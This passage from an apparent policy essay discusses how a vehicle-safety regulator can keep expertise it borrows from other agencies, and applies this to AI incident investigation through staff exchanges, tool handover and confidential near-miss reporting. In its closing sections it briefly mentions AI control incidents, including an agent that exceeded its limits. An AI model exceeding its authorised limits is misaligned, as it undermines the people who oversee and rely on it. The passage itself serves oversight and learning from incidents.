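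Budget papers could help show which reading is right. If NHTSA or the officials reviewing its budget had cited NASA's availability as a reason not to hire, that would be strong evidence that borrowing delayed the work. If NHTSA had cited the study when asking for software engineers, that would support the opposite view. A yearly count of NHTSA's software engineers from 2005 onwards would also help, as would a comparison with regulators that faced a similar scandal but did not borrow experts. Later requests for outside help could also be useful evidence, because an agency that has learned something should ask narrower and more technical questions.

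### How to keep what the experts learned

The most direct way for the regulator to retain knowledge is to have its staff work inside the borrowed team. At least two should take part in the technical tests, so that the regulator still has someone who understands them if one resigns. They could run tests and keep notes, while the borrowed experts made the final decisions about the findings. Otherwise the team could lose its independence.

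The agreement should also require the experts to hand over their tools and data in a usable form. In an AI case, these would include the test prompts, the model's settings, the code that scored its answers and a record of failed tests. Before the team leaves, the regulator's staff should repeat an important test without help. Otherwise, they can end up using a tool that nobody fully understands, as DOT OIG found at NHTSA. Staff there used a statistical test that should have given the same result each time they ran it on the same data in the same order. It gave different results, and managers didn't consider this a problem.

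Even a tool that another agency builds specifically for the regulator can fall short. The Volpe Center worked on NHTSA's main defects database in the early 2000s. DOT OIG noted that the estimated development cost rose from $5.35 million to $9.4 million and the schedule doubled to 42 months. The finished database still lacked the analytical functions meant to help staff find defects.

Staff exchanges can keep a regulator's knowledge current between incidents. Assignments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act can last two years and be extended by up to two more. A regulator could bring in a university researcher, or send one of its own engineers to a national laboratory on the condition that they return. Exchanges may be more realistic than expecting to keep highly paid specialists for a whole career. The regulator should avoid relying on one lending body, because CAISSI's leaders have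 changed repeatedly in 2026. A shared team can also disappear in the middle of an investigation, as the Cyber Safety Review Board did.

The fourth method is a shared record of incidents and near-misses. A good model is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the FAA since 1976. Pilots, controllers and others report problems confidentially, and NASA removes identifying details before it shares the reports. The FAA generally doesn't use the reports to punish the people who sent them. In this case the lending agency, NASA, keeps the knowledge for the regulator. Another model is the FDA's network of hospitals that volunteer detailed reports about medical devices, including close calls. The National Academies suggested it as a model for NHTSA.

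Existing public records of AI incidents contain much less technical detail. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which relies mainly on news stories. Only 48 had a tagged response, such as an acknowledgement from a developer or deployer. Richards and colleagues found the database useful for studying how companies and the public react to harm, but accepted that it had fallen short of its original purpose of helping engineers avoid repeated failures.

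They also described an exception, the fatal Uber crash in Tempe. Another researcher identified 24 sources of risk from the official investigators' reports and other public accounts of the crash. A shared record is therefore much more valuable when it includes investigators' findings as well as news reports.

### How quickly knowledge about AI goes out of date

The test results in NHTSA's sudden-acceleration study stayed useful for some years, but results for a particular AI model may be out of date within months. For example, OpenAI deactivated the main model behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face soon after the attack. An investigation of the attack that took 617 days, the average for NHTSA's preliminary evaluations in the 2018–2019 sample, would not finish until March 2028.

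Knowledge of how to investigate should remain useful after the results in the original report are obsolete. For example, staff who had learned to do the random check that exposed the missing transcripts at OpenAI could use it equally well on a new model, provided that the logs existed.

The categories in an incident record can also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a scheme based on the AI methods in use before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". But if the people running the record keep changing the categories, they cannot easily compare one year with another. They can reduce this problem by keeping each incident's original description and evidence, so that someone can reclassify the incident later.

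In the US, NIST, the NSA and CISA now invite AI developers to add to this knowledge through channels for reporting control incidents and near-misses. Sidhu and colleagues had found in July that AI had no widely adopted system for monitoring near-misses, so these channels could fill an important gap.

But the reporting is voluntary, and a company may be reluctant to describe a failure that could lead to a lawsuit or a penalty. The agencies could remove names and limit how regulators use the reports, as in aviation. They would also need to pass on the technical details. If NHTSA learned only that an unnamed agent had exceeded its limits, its engineers would have little to look for in a car. If they also knew the agent's instructions, what it did and which safeguards failed, they could test whether a driving system had a similar weakness.
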